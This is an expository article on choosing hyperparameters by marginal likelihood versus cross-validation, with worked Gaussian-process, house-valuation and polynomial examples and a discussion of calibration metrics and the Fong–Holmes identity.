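# Marginal likelihood and cross-validation for setting the uncertainty of deployed predictors

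## What the two criteria measure and what a deployed predictor needs

Many statistical and machine-learning models attach a measure of uncertainty to each prediction, such as an interval around a forecast temperature or a probability for a diagnosis. The width of such an interval depends partly on the data and partly on hyperparameters, a few settings that someone has to fix before inferring the model's ordinary parameters. Statisticians have two main ways of choosing hyperparameters from data. One is to maximise the marginal likelihood, also called the evidence, which is the probability the model gives to all the training data after averaging over its parameters. This is a form of empirical Bayes, the general name for setting a prior from the data. The other is cross-validation, which involves fitting the model to part of the data, scoring its predictions on the rest, repeating this over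 different splits, and keeping the hyperparameters with the best score.

The two criteria often give similar uncertainty estimates. Their differences matter most in systems where a person doesn't check every output, because those systems use the error bar to choose which outputs a person checks.

### A house price with an error bar

American mortgage lenders use automated valuation models, programs that estimate what a home would sell for. Each estimate comes with a forecast standard deviation (FSD), given as a percentage of the estimate. Clear Capital sells such a model, and its glossary entry *FSD (forecast standard deviation)* gives the example of a home valued at $100,000 with an FSD of 10%, which has a 68.3% chance of lying between $90,000 and $110,000.

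For loans of up to 500,000 dollars, CMG Home Loans accepts the first model's valuation if the FSD is 20 or less. Otherwise the lender tries a second company's model, with the same limit. If that also fails, an analyst reviews the property by hand, and if that review fails, the lender offers the borrower a full appraisal. The FSD alone determines whether a model's valuation is accepted, so the process depends on a reported FSD of 20 matching the actual spread of the model's errors.

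### Where a Gaussian process gets its error bars

A Gaussian process shows where such a number can come from, because every step has a formula. It is a probability distribution over functions. Engineers use it as a cheap stand-in for slow simulations, a use that Li and Wang (2025), in *Gaussian Processes Regression for Uncertainty Quantification*, introduce for beginners. Its central ingredient is the kernel, a rule for how strongly the function's values at two inputs go together. For houses, x might be floor area and location, y the logarithm of the price, and the kernel would express the assumption that similar homes fetch similar prices. A common first choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

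k(x, x′) = a² exp(−|x − x′|² / 2ℓ²)

Each observed price also carries independent Gaussian noise with variance σ², so the model has three hyperparameters. The amplitude a is the typical size of the function's swings. Murray and Onken explain in *Gaussian Processes and Kernels* that about two-thirds of a long stretch of the function lies within ±a of its mean. The length scale ℓ is roughly the distance between turning points. The noise σ is the scatter that would remain among the prices of identical homes.

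Now take n past sales with outputs y. Let K be the n × n matrix of kernel values between their inputs, and C = K + σ²I the covariance matrix of the noisy observations. For a new input x, let **k** be the list of kernel values between x and each past sale. Conditioning on the data gives a Gaussian prediction for the function at x, with mean m and variance v:

m(x) = **k**ᵀ C⁻¹ y

v(x) = a² − **k**ᵀ C⁻¹ **k**

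An actual sale price also includes noise, so its variance is s² = v + σ², and the 95% interval is m ± 1.96 s. The variance v is the prior variance a² minus the part that nearby data explain. Far from any past sale, **k** is close to zero, so almost nothing is subtracted and the error bar returns to nearly its full prior width.

Rasmussen and Williams point out, in the chapter *Regression* of their textbook on Gaussian processes, that the observed outputs y do not occur in the variance formula. Given the hyperparameters, the error bars depend only on where the training inputs lie, so a model that missed every price badly would have the same error bars as one that got every price right. The observed prices can influence the error bars only through the choice of a, ℓ and σ, which is why the criterion for choosing them matters so much.

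Multiplying a² and σ² by the same factor leaves the mean unchanged but multiplies every variance by that factor. Checking the accuracy of the mean predictions therefore cannot reveal an error in the overall scale of the uncertainty.

A worked example in *Regression* shows the effect of the other settings. The data came from a Gaussian process with ℓ = 1, a = 1 and σ = 0.1. Rasmussen and Williams forced ℓ down to 0.3 and re-optimised the other two. The noise estimate fell to 0.00005, so the model had to bend the function sharply to fit neighbouring points with different values, and the error bars grew rapidly in the gaps between points. With ℓ forced up to 3, the noise estimate rose to 0.89, and the model treated real variation as noise around a slowly varying function. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher for the true settings than for either alternative.

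### The marginal likelihood and its Occam factor

For a Gaussian process the marginal likelihood is an average over functions:

p(y | X, θ) = ∫ p(y | f) p(f | X, θ) df

Here X stands for the training inputs, f for the function's values at those inputs, and θ for the hyperparameters. One can picture drawing many functions from the prior, working out how probable the observed prices would be under each, and taking the mean. Nobody has to run that simulation, because y is itself Gaussian with covariance C, and the average is simply that Gaussian's density at the data:

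log p(y | X, θ) = −½ yᵀC⁻¹y − ½ log |C| − (n/2) log 2π

Rasmussen (2022), in *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*, describes the first term as data fit and the second as a complexity penalty. A large enough amplitude can always bring the first term close to its maximum of zero, but it also increases the log-determinant, which lowers the marginal likelihood. The square root of |C| is proportional to the volume of the region over which the model spreads its probability, so a model that covers many possible data sets assigns low density to the one that occurred.

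In a model with ordinary weights, the same penalty is called the Occam factor. Suppose there is one weight, with a prior spread evenly over a range of width W, and the data narrow it down to a range of width d. The marginal likelihood is then approximately the likelihood at the best fit multiplied by the Occam factor, d/W, which is the fraction of the prior range that remains plausible given the data. The University of Edinburgh's course notes *Bayesian model choice* illustrate the penalty with dice. Someone picks at random between a ten-sided die and a million-sided die and rolls a 5. The ten-sided die produces a 5 with probability 1/10 and the million-sided die with probability 1/1,000,000, so the odds are 100,000 to one in favor of the ten-sided die.

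A wide prior gives wide error bars where data are sparse, but the Occam factor penalises wide priors. Maximising the marginal likelihood therefore narrows the error bars until the loss of fit outweighs the gain from a smaller penalty.

Teachers of the subject disagree about how well the marginal likelihood protects against overfitting. Rasmussen writes in his slides that Occam's razor is automatic and avoids overfitting. Murray and Onken warn students not to believe claims that maximising the marginal likelihood can't overfit, and suggest a penalty that keeps the noise estimate from getting too small. Both views have merit, because the marginal likelihood averages over the function values but the hyperparameters are still optimised, and the averaging gives less protection as the number of hyperparameters grows.

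### Cross-validation and the score it needs

Cross-validation measures how well a model fitted to some of the data predicts the rest. In k-fold cross-validation, the analyst splits the data into k parts, often five or ten, and predicts each part from the others. Leave-one-out cross-validation sets k to n, the number of data points, and predicts each point from all the others. Validation search is a version that takes less computation. The analyst tries a list of hyperparameter values and keeps whichever scores best on one fixed held-out set.

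The choice of score matters as much as the choice of split. The log predictive score is the logarithm of the probability density that the model gave to the outcome that then happened. For a Gaussian prediction with mean μᵢ and standard deviation sᵢ it is

log p(yᵢ) = −½ log(2π sᵢ²) − (yᵢ − μᵢ)² / 2sᵢ²

The first part penalises a wide error bar and the second penalises an error that is large relative to the error bar, so a model can't keep improving its score just by widening its intervals. Squared error does not include the error bar sᵢ at all. Williams (2006) notes in *Model Selection for Gaussian Processes* that leave-one-out squared error does not determine the overall scale of the kernel, so a Gaussian process tuned that way has arbitrary error bars.

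The usual fix is to set the scale in a second step. In *Optimal Linear Interpolation under Differential Information* (2026), for example, the shape of the kernel comes from leave-one-out squared error, and the scale then comes from a separate condition on the leave-one-out variances. Naslidnyk, Kanagawa and colleagues (2023) show in *Comparing Scale Parameter Estimators for Gaussian Process Interpolation* that, under the log predictive score, the best variance multiplier is the average of the squared leave-one-out errors, with each error first divided by the model's standard deviation for it at unit scale. If the errors are twice as large as the unit-scale error bars imply, this rule doubles the error bars.

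Leave-one-out looks expensive, since it seems to call for n separate fits. For Gaussian processes it does not. Sundararajan and Keerthi (2001), in *Predictive approaches for choosing hyperparameters in Gaussian processes*, proposed the leave-one-out log score as a way to set hyperparameters, with formulas that need only the matrix C⁻¹ from a single fit:

μᵢ = yᵢ − [C⁻¹y]ᵢ / [C⁻¹]ᵢᵢ

sᵢ² = 1 / [C⁻¹]ᵢᵢ

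The joint density of the observations is proportional to exp(−½ yᵀC⁻¹y). When every observation except yᵢ is held constant, the exponent is a quadratic in yᵢ whose squared term has the coefficient −½[C⁻¹]ᵢᵢ. The conditional distribution of yᵢ is therefore Gaussian with variance 1/[C⁻¹]ᵢᵢ, and completing the square gives its mean. Inserting the mean and variance into the log predictive score and summing over i gives the whole criterion, including noise.

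Leaving out a data point does not help if a near-copy of it stays in the training data. *Parametric spatio-temporal reduced-order modelling via Spectral Proper Orthogonal Decomposition* (2026) deals with simulated trajectories in which neighbouring blocks of time are almost identical, so leaving out one step gives a far too optimistic estimate. It leaves out entire trajectories instead. For houses, the same problem would arise with two flats on the same staircase that sold in the same month. The held-out cases have to differ from the training data about as much as the cases the predictor will meet in use.

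### When no setting of the model is right

Statisticians call a model well-specified if some setting of it describes how the data arose, and misspecified if none does. For example, a model is misspecified if the real function has jumps but the kernel allows only smooth functions. Both criteria have good theory behind them when the model is well-specified, but we shouldn't expect a house-price model to be.

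The Edinburgh notes plot an example where the model is wrong but its uncertainty is tiny. The data follow a bend, but the model allows only straight lines. Twelve lines drawn from the fitted distribution lie almost on top of one another, because the data are improbable under every line but far less improbable under the best one, which gets nearly all the weight.

According to Williams, the marginal likelihood gives the probability of the data under the model's assumptions, whereas leave-one-out cross-validation estimates predictive performance whether or not those assumptions hold. Cross-validation should therefore be more robust to misspecification, although this argument concerns what each quantity estimates and is not yet evidence that the estimates are good. *On the Brittleness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Optimization* (Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues,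 2026) raises the related concern that maximising the marginal likelihood finds the best available setting of the chosen kernel without indicating when the kernel itself is a poor choice.

### What each criterion costs

For a Gaussian process, evaluating the marginal likelihood once requires a Cholesky factorisation of C, which splits the matrix into triangular factors and takes about n³/6 operations. With 10,000 past sales that is about 1.7 × 10¹¹ operations, a modest job for a modern computer. Refitting the model 10,000 times, once with each sale left out, would take 10,000 times as many. The leave-one-out errors can instead be computed in closed form from the same Cholesky factor, so *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) treats them as a diagnostic that needs no further factorisation.

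The leave-one-out score takes more computation to optimise than the marginal likelihood. An optimiser needs the slope of the criterion with respect to each hyperparameter. Once C⁻¹ is available, each extra slope takes on the order of n² operations for the marginal likelihood, but a full matrix multiplication, of order n³, for the leave-one-out score. Williams compared the two on robot-arm data with 21 inputs and 23 hyperparameters, and found similar accuracy but quicker optimisation with the marginal likelihood.

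Neural networks have no exact counterpart to these shortcuts. Five-fold cross-validation requires training five networks for every candidate value, so practitioners tend to tune only one or two hyperparameters by validation search. A grid of five values for each of 23 hyperparameters would have about 10¹⁶ combinations.

Holding out 200 of 1,000 cases for validation leaves 800 for fitting, while the marginal likelihood needs no held-out cases. Leave-one-out holds out only one point at a time, but its score is noisy when n is small, and this shows up in experiments. In the conference version of their paper, Sundararajan and Keerthi tested both criteria on two problems about an electrical circuit, with 100 training sets of each size, and measured the average negative log predictive score on new points (lower is better). On the first problem, the marginal likelihood scored 7.24 and leave-one-out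 7.29 with 50 training points. Leave-one-out was better with 100 points, 6.65 against 6.71, and also with 200. On the second problem, the marginal likelihood was better at every size, by 0.20 with 50 points but only 0.02 with 200.

Johnson and colleagues found much the same pattern in 2026 on engineering benchmarks with 4 to 80 inputs. With five training points per input, the leave-one-out models had the worst uncertainty estimates on every benchmark but one, because their intervals were too narrow. With twenty points per input, leave-one-out produced the best model on one hard function in both 20 and 40 dimensions. The researchers ran these tests in their own software, which maximises the marginal likelihood by default, so some of the gap may come from tuning. Still, two studies decades apart found leave-one-out risky when data are scarce, and for a system that has to flag its own errors,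 intervals that are too narrow are worse than intervals that are too wide.

### Measuring whether the error bars are right

The most direct test is coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the stated intervals. Gordon, who directed collateral modelling at the American mortgage company Freddie Mac, explained in *Metrics Matter* (2005) how lenders can run this test on house valuations. They collect sales too recent to be in the public records, draw an interval of one FSD either side of each valuation, and count how many sale prices fall inside. About 68% should. An interval of 1.28 FSDs either side should contain 80%, and one of 1.65 FSDs should contain 90%.

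More generally, a predictor is calibrated when its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. The table shows what happens to a Gaussian predictor with correct means when every standard deviation is off by the same factor.

| Stated standard deviation ÷ true one | Coverage of "68%" intervals | Coverage of "95%" intervals | Extra NLL per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 67% | 0.81 |
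| 1 | 68% | 95% | 0 |
| 2 | 95% | 99.99% | 0.32 |

If error bars are half the proper size, a nominal 95% interval extends only 0.98 true standard deviations each way instead of 1.96, and it covers 67% of Gaussian outcomes. If they are double the proper size, the interval extends 3.92 standard deviations and misses about one outcome in eleven thousand. Gordon's advice to check that coverage is *at least* 68% detects error bars that are too small but not ones that are too large. With 100 sales, the measured coverage at one FSD has a standard error of nearly five percentage points, so the check would easily detect error bars at half their proper size but could miss ones that are 10% too small, which lower coverage only from 68% to 63%.

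The last column gives the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is the log predictive score with its sign reversed, so lower is better. Halving the error bars raises the NLL more than twice as much as doubling them. Cross-validation with the log score aims to minimise NLL on new data, so it also penalises overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence.

A deployed predictor needs sharp (narrow) intervals as well as good coverage. A model that gave every home the city's average price, with the city's overall spread as the error bar, could have perfect coverage, but its intervals would be too wide to be useful to a lender. Among calibrated predictors, the sharper one is better. NLL rewards both calibration and sharpness, and so does the interval score that Johnson and colleagues use, which is the width of the interval plus a penalty proportional to how far the true value lies outside it. For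 a 95% interval, the penalty is 40 times that distance.

An average can also hide poor performance on the cases that matter. If prediction intervals cover the sale price for 99% of ordinary homes, which are 90% of all homes, but only 59% of unusual ones, overall coverage is still 95%.

Classifiers output a probability for each class instead of an interval, and their calibration is commonly measured by expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, test cases are sorted into bins by the model's confidence in its top answer. ECE is the average gap between a bin's mean confidence and its share of correct answers, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. Johnson and colleagues use ten bins of equal width. ECE has the same limitation as coverage. A classifier that gave 70% confidence to every answer and got 70% right would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would not help identify the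 wrong 30%.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen normal case. A value of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every error bar doesn't change it.

### Two ways to flag

The lender's rule sends a valuation to a person if its error bar is wider than a fixed tolerance. In an example from AVMetrics, a firm that tests valuation models, a stricter cut-off at an FSD of 12 keeps more than 75% of valuations, with a mean absolute error of 5.3%. This kind of rule depends on the absolute scale of the uncertainty. If a model's FSDs are half what they should be, the lender's limit of 20 lets through every home with a true FSD between 20 and 40 without review. If they are double, analysts needlessly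 review homes with a true FSD between 10 and 20. A uniform error like this is easy to correct afterwards with a single multiplier fitted on held-out data, as temperature scaling does for classifiers.

The alternative is to flag a fixed share, for example the most uncertain 5%, which sends 50 out of 1,000 valuations to analysts. Only the ranking matters here, so the same 50 homes are flagged whether the FSDs are all correct, all halved or all doubled.

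A wrong length scale, however, can change which homes go to the analyst first. Suppose a Gaussian process with amplitude 1 and no noise makes predictions for two homes in separate, sparsely covered parts of the input space. Home A has one comparable sale, at distance 1. Home B lies midway between two sales, each at distance 1.5. With ℓ = 0.7, the standard deviations are 0.93 for A and 0.99 for B, so B goes first. With ℓ = 3, they are 0.32 and 0.17, so A goes first. With a short length scale, only the nearest sale carries any information, and A's is nearer. With a long one, having a sale on each side reduces uncertainty more than having one close by. No single multiplier can correct the standard deviations, because the error differs from home to home. The ratio of noise to amplitude can also reorder cases.

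An operator who flags by tolerance should look first at coverage and NLL, and one who flags a fixed share should look first at AUROC. But flagging a fixed share keeps the analysts' workload constant while letting the risk vary. If the housing market changed and half the valuations became unreliable, the rule would still send only 50 homes in every 1,000 to an analyst.

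## Comparing polynomial models: how the two criteria are related

An analyst fitting a trend of sale price against floor area might choose between a constant, a straight line and a curve with a squared term, which are polynomials of degree 0, 1 and 2. Each one contains the simpler ones as special cases, which makes them a common test for methods of choosing a model. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, proved that the log marginal likelihood is a sum of cross-validation scores, even though the marginal likelihood averages over a prior and cross-validation predicts held-out data. Their proof makes it possible to find exactly where the two criteria disagree.

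### A sum over every way of holding data out

Let S(p) be the leave-p-out score. To compute it, the analyst holds out p of the n data points, fits the model to the other n − p, and takes the average log predictive score of the held-out points. S(p) is the mean of that average over every possible choice of p points. S(1) is the leave-one-out score per data point. S(n) holds out everything, so the model has to predict from its prior alone. The identity is:

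log p(y₁, …, yₙ) = S(1) + S(2) + … + S(n)

For two data points the proof takes two lines. A joint probability can be split in either order, and averaging the two versions gives the result:

log p(y₁, y₂) = log p(y₁) + log p(y₂ | y₁) = log p(y₂) + log p(y₁ | y₂)

log p(y₁, y₂) = ½[log p(y₂ | y₁) + log p(y₁ | y₂)] + ½[log p(y₁) + log p(y₂)] = S(1) + S(2)

With n points there are n! orderings instead of two. In any one ordering, the log marginal likelihood is a sum of n log scores, each for a point predicted from the points before it. The total is the same for every ordering, so averaging over the orderings leaves it unchanged. Across the orderings, each training set of size k is paired equally often with each point outside it, so the predictions made from k points have an average score of S(n − k). Summing these averages from k = 0 to k = n − 1 gives the identity. With 100 data points there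 are about 10³⁰ possible held-out sets, and the marginal likelihood accounts for all of them in a single integral.

The identity depends on the log predictive score. Fong and Holmes prove that, among scores that fall steadily as the model's loss rises, only the log predictive score gives a total that doesn't depend on the order of the data. The identity doesn't hold for cross-validation with squared error.

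### Two observations and a vague prior

Two observations both equal 2, and the model treats each as an unknown mean plus noise of variance 1. The mean has a Gaussian prior centred on 0 with variance s². If s² = 4, the prediction for the first observation is centred on 0 with variance 5 (prior plus noise), and the prediction for the second, given the first, is centred on 1.6 with variance 1.8. If s² = 10,000, the first prediction has variance 10,001, and the second is centred on 2.0 with variance 2.0.

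| Prior variance s² | S(1), leave-one-out | S(2), no training data | Log marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1.257 | −2.124 | −3.38 |
| 10,000 | −1.265 | −5.524 | −6.79 |

The leave-one-out score hardly changes. The log marginal likelihood drops by 3.41, which makes the data about 30 times less probable, and all but 0.01 of the drop is in the term that uses no training data. Each further hundredfold increase in s² lowers that term by another 2.3, without limit.

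The fitted models are nearly identical, and a user who saw only the error bars could not tell which prior the analyst had chosen. After fitting to both observations, the model with s² = 4 predicts a third at 1.78 with a standard deviation of 1.20, and the model with s² = 10,000 predicts it at 2.00 with a standard deviation of 1.22.

This effect is weaker with larger data sets, but it does not disappear. Fong and Holmes point out that 10% of the terms in the sum come from predictions that use, on average, less than 5% of the available training data.

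### The polynomial experiment

To see how this affects the choice between models, Fong and Holmes generated 100 data points from a straight line with intercept 1, slope 0.5 and unit noise, then compared polynomials of degree 0, 1 and 2. Every model had the same vague prior on its intercept and a Gaussian prior with variance s² on any other coefficients. They ran the comparison with s² set to 0.1, 1 and 10,000 in turn.

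As a remedy, they also tried scoring only after the model has trained on a preparatory share of the data, and they suggest a share of 10% or 50%. This keeps S(1) to S(P) and drops the rest, so the model always has at least n − P training points when it makes a prediction. The table gives the results, with these scores rescaled to the size of the full marginal likelihood. Higher (less negative) scores are better.

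| s² | Degree | Log marginal likelihood | Scored after 10 points | Scored after 50 points | Scored after 90 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| any | 0 | −158.82 | −153.80 | −153.21 | −153.06 |
| 0.1 | 1 (true) | −155.57 | −150.39 | −149.55 | −149.27 |
| 0.1 | 2 | −156.12 | −150.94 | −149.81 | −149.38 |
| 1 | 1 (true) | −156.26 | −150.77 | −149.66 | −149.34 |
| 1 | 2 | −157.80 | −151.90 | −150.04 | −149.50 |
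| 10,000 | 1 (true) | −160.81 | −150.91 | −149.68 | −149.35 |
| 10,000 | 2 | −166.93 | −152.30 | −150.08 | −149.53 |

With s² at 0.1 or 1, the marginal likelihood is highest for the true degree. With s² at 10,000, it favors the constant over the true model by about 7 to 1. Raising s² from 1 to 10,000 lowers the log marginal likelihood by 4.55 for the straight line and 9.13 for the quadratic, or roughly 4.6 for each coefficient that has the vague prior. Once the model has ten preparatory points, the same change lowers the score by only 0.14 for the straight line and 0.40 for the quadratic. All the prepared scores are highest for degree 1, whatever the prior.

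The remedy has its own setting, the number of preparatory points, which affects the comparison. With s² = 1, the straight line beats the quadratic by 1.13 after 10 preparatory points, by 0.38 after 50 and by only 0.16 after 90. Once the quadratic has been fitted to most of the data, its extra coefficient is mostly constrained to be close to zero, so including it does little harm.

Fong and Holmes found the same sensitivity in a standard data set of 332 cases on diabetes among Pima Indians. They tested whether a model with glucose and blood pressure should also include a measure of family history. Under one prior, the log marginal likelihood favoured including it, at −168.93 with family history and −170.00 without. With ten times the prior variance, the two models were almost level, at −173.10 with it and −173.05 without. The distribution of the fitted coefficient looked the same under both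 priors and was clearly away from zero. After a 10% preparatory share, the cross-validation score favoured including family history under both priors.

Statisticians began using some of the data to prepare the prior in the 1990s, when they wanted to compare models whose priors were too vague to give a usable marginal likelihood. Gustafsson and Villani (2026), in *Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers*, recommend computing the prepared score as the log marginal likelihood of all the data minus that of the preparatory part. The more usual method draws many parameter values from the fitted distribution and averages the density that each gives to a held-out point. If the point is an outlier, a few draws dominate the average and its logarithm comes out too low on average, by an amount that grows exponentially with the squared distance of the outlier from the prediction.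 This bias matters for a system that must flag its own errors, because outliers reveal whether its error bars are wide enough. Gaussian processes with Gaussian noise avoid the problem, since their predictive densities have exact formulas.

### Judging the prior or the trained model

In *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) take a stronger position. They don't regard sensitivity to the prior as a defect, because the marginal likelihood is by definition the probability that the prior would generate the training data. That is the right quantity for comparing fixed hypotheses, such as general relativity and its rivals as explanations of Mercury's orbit. But someone choosing a predictor wants to know how well the model will predict new data after training.

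The log marginal likelihood equals a fit term minus a distance term. The fit is the average log likelihood of the training data over the fitted distribution of the parameters. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of that distribution from the prior. In the two-observation example, raising s² from 4 to 10,000 barely changes the fit, from −2.33 to −2.34, but increases the distance from 1.05 to 4.45. Almost all of the drop in the log marginal likelihood therefore comes from the distance between the prior and the fitted distribution, whereas a deployed predictor starts from the fitted distribution.

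Lotfi and colleagues describe two ways this can spoil hyperparameter tuning. The first is underfitting. Suppose the best parameter values are large, some moderately good values are small, and everything in between fits badly. A prior wide enough to include the best values also includes many bad ones, so the marginal likelihood is higher for a narrow prior that excludes the best values. Enough data will outweigh this effect.

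The second is overfitting, which affects error bars more directly. Lotfi and colleagues built a Gaussian process whose mean function was a small neural network, and tuned the network's weights by maximising the marginal likelihood. The complexity penalty in a Gaussian process, ½ log |C|, depends only on the covariance, so it does not penalise a complex mean. The mean overfitted the training points, and outside their range the model made poor predictions with narrow error bars.

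Their partial remedy is the conditional marginal likelihood, which drops the first m − 1 terms of the sum:

log p(yₘ, …, yₙ | y₁, …, yₘ₋₁) = Σᵢ₌ₘⁿ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

For a single ordering of the data, this is the prepared score of Fong and Holmes. Lotfi and colleagues add its use for tuning: software can follow its slope to adjust thousands of hyperparameters at once, which ordinary cross-validation can't do. They expect the largest gains over the full marginal likelihood on small data sets, but they don't expect it to eliminate overfitting, because maximising it still fits the held-out points.

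*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) disputes the diagnosis, citing PAC-Bayes theorems, which bound a model's error on new data in terms of its training fit and its distance from the prior. A high marginal likelihood makes such a bound tighter, so it does provide a guarantee about new data. Lotfi and colleagues accept the connection but deny that it justifies tuning by the marginal likelihood. They have a point, because the model with the better guarantee doesn't necessarily have the lower error.

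The other challenge came from *On Bayesian Model Selection*, a 2024 post on the blog track of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. A learning curve plots the loss on the next point against the number of training points. The negative log marginal likelihood is the area under the whole curve, the negative log conditional marginal likelihood is the area under its last stretch, and the leave-one-out loss is its height at the right-hand end. The blogger argues that the area matters for a model that keeps learning from its cases after release, while the height at the end matters for a model that is trained once and then frozen. Most deployed predictors are frozen between updates, so on this argument leave-one-out or a validation set is the natural criterion, and the conditional marginal likelihood approximates it.

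To show that any criterion can fail, the blogger ran a regression with 64 inputs, up to 500 training points and three different priors. The full marginal likelihood did not identify the best model, and the conditional version, which conditions on half the data, identified it only after four-fifths of the data had been included. The post also reports a coding error in one of the neural-network experiments, which Lotfi and colleagues corrected without changing their conclusion. In a reply printed with the post, they say that they never offered the conditional marginal likelihood as a replacement for cross-validation. They also describe an exact experiment of theirs, using a model built from sine waves, in which the full marginal likelihood chose the better model with fewer than 50 data points or more than 296, and the worse one in between. This fits the learning-curve picture, because with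 a moderate amount of data the early part of the curve still accounts for most of the area under it but no longer indicates how the curve ends.

The blogger argues, without a formal proof, that all these criteria rank models the same way given enough data, because the curve's average height approaches its final height. The argument works if the models' curves end at different heights. A straight line and a quadratic, both fitted to straight-line data, end at the same height, and the criteria never come to agree on how to rank them.

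### Whether leave-one-out finds the true model

A model selection method is consistent if its probability of picking the true model tends to one as the amount of data grows. According to Fong and Holmes, Shao proved in 1993 that leave-one-out cross-validation is not consistent for choosing between linear models. Cross-validation is consistent only if the fraction of the data held out tends to one.

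Gronau and Wagenmakers (2018), in *Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, compare two models of a process that can succeed or fail. In the simple model it always succeeds, and in the complex model its success rate is unknown, with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. Suppose all n trials succeed. Trained on n − 1 successes, the complex model gives the next success a probability of n/(n + 1), so its log score is about 1/n lower than the simple model's on each held-out trial. Over all n trials, the total difference tends to 1. The simple model's weight therefore tends to e/(1 + e), about 0.731, and more data can't raise it above that.

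The marginal likelihood does accumulate support for the simple model. The complex model's probability for the whole series is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ × … × n/(n + 1), which equals 1/(n + 1). After 1,000 successes, the odds in favour of the simple model are 1,001 to 1, against 2.7 to 1 by leave-one-out. On a log scale, about half of that difference comes from the first 20 trials, when the complex model had the least data to predict from. Leave-one-out never scores such predictions, because it predicts each trial from the other 999.

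Gronau and Wagenmakers get the same limit of 0.731 when testing whether a Gaussian mean is exactly zero. With some priors, more data that agree perfectly with the simple model even lower its weight. They attribute this to the shared training set, which helps the complex model more because only that model has parameters to fit.

In reply, Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2018), in *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"*, question whether the failure matters. If the data agree with the simple model, the complex model learns to make the same predictions, so the choice between them makes little difference. For prediction they generally prefer the larger model, provided that it passes its checks, because it tends to have thicker tails and so allows more for rare events. They also object that if none of the candidate models could have produced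 the data, the marginal likelihood still ends up strongly favouring whichever is closest, whereas leave-one-out can leave the choice open. *Identifying the Best Approximating Model in Bayesian Phylogenetics* reaches a similar conclusion in the study of evolutionary trees, where every model is a heavy simplification. It finds that Bayes factors, which are ratios of marginal likelihoods, are inadequate for finding the best approximation, and that leave-one-out is the best choice.

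For a deployed predictor, the polynomial table supports Vehtari and colleagues. After 90 points with s² = 1, wrongly choosing the quadratic worsens the score by 0.0016 per prediction, while wrongly choosing the constant worsens it by 0.037, over twenty times as much. Leave-one-out regularly chooses the quadratic wrongly. In large samples it behaves like the Akaike information criterion, which adds a coefficient if that raises the best log likelihood by more than one, and a useless coefficient passes this test about 16% of the time however much data there is. But the loss from each such mistake shrinks as the data grow.

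The stakes are clearer in the success-or-failure example if the simple model is slightly wrong. Suppose the process fails on average once in 1,000 trials. A run of 500 trials then has a 61% chance of containing no failure. After such a run, what chance of failure should a system report for the next trial?

| Method | Reported chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Complex model alone | 2 in 1,000 |
| Average weighted by leave-one-out | 0.5 in 1,000 |
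| Average weighted by marginal likelihood, from even prior odds | 4 in 1,000,000 |
| Simple model alone | 0 |

The third answer is 250 times too small because of the growing confidence that Gronau and Wagenmakers ask of a criterion. Leave-one-out does better here because its support for the simple model is so weak, but that is partly luck. Vehtari and colleagues recommend stacking, which chooses the mixture of models with the best leave-one-out score, and stacking gives the simple model all the weight after any number of successes. They acknowledge the underlying problem, which is that cross-validation treats the observed data as a sample of the future, so it predicts no failures if the data contain none. Gronau and Wagenmakers (2019) ask in *Rejoinder* whether someone who has seen two white swans should disregard the possibility of a black one. Both sides' methods can be badly wrong about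 failures that haven't happened yet, and the safest entry in the table is the larger model that Vehtari and colleagues would keep for prediction.

### Tuning a setting and picking a model

The examples so far mostly involve choosing between models whose priors are already fixed. Choosing a length scale or a prior variance is different because the analyst searches a continuous range. Gronau and Wagenmakers call the distinction between estimating a parameter and comparing models arbitrary, and in one sense they are right. A straight line is a quadratic whose squared term has a prior variance of zero, so choosing a degree is the same as choosing between two values of that variance. Still, the arguments above are not equally strong in both tasks.

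Prior sensitivity is a much smaller problem for tuning. In the polynomial table, the marginal likelihood favoured the wrong degree only when s² was set to 10,000 by hand. Among the three values of s², the marginal likelihood is highest at 0.1 for both the straight line and the quadratic, and with s² chosen this way it correctly favours the straight line over the other two degrees. Every prepared score is also best at s² = 0.1, but the scores are less sensitive to the choice. For the straight line, the marginal likelihood varies by 5.24 across the three values, while the score after 90 points varies by 0.08. Sensitivity to the prior is a nuisance when comparing models, but an optimiser needs it to set the prior.

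The two-observation example shows how weak that signal is in the leave-one-out score. The marginal likelihood is highest at s² = 3.5, and the leave-one-out score at about 7.3. The leave-one-out score falls only from −1.250 at its maximum to −1.265 at s² = 10,000, so a little noise in the data could move the maximum almost anywhere. The difference between 3.5 and 7.3 wouldn't matter here, since the standard deviation for the next observation is 1.20 with the first and 1.21 with the second.

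The consistency argument is much weaker when the marginal likelihood is used for tuning. Suppose n observations have a true mean of zero and unit noise, and the analyst sets the prior variance s² by maximising the marginal likelihood. The best value is the squared sample mean minus 1/n, or zero if that is negative. It is zero, which amounts to choosing the simple model, whenever the sample mean is within one standard error of zero. This happens 68% of the time at any sample size, so the marginal likelihood keeps the unneeded parameter in the other 32%. The marginal likelihood is consistent when the prior width stays fixed as the data grow, but optimising s² narrows the prior as n increases, which weakens the penalty for the extra parameter. The harm is small because the surplus variance is of order 1/n.

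The overfitting that Lotfi and colleagues describe works in the opposite direction. It is worse in tuning than in choosing among three polynomials, because an optimiser can adjust far more settings. Cross-validation has the same weakness when tuning optimises its score directly. Keeping the number of tuned settings small, or checking the result on data not used for tuning, guards against this. For Gaussian processes, *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) similarly recommends comparing kernels by the marginal likelihood, then validating the winner by cross-validation.

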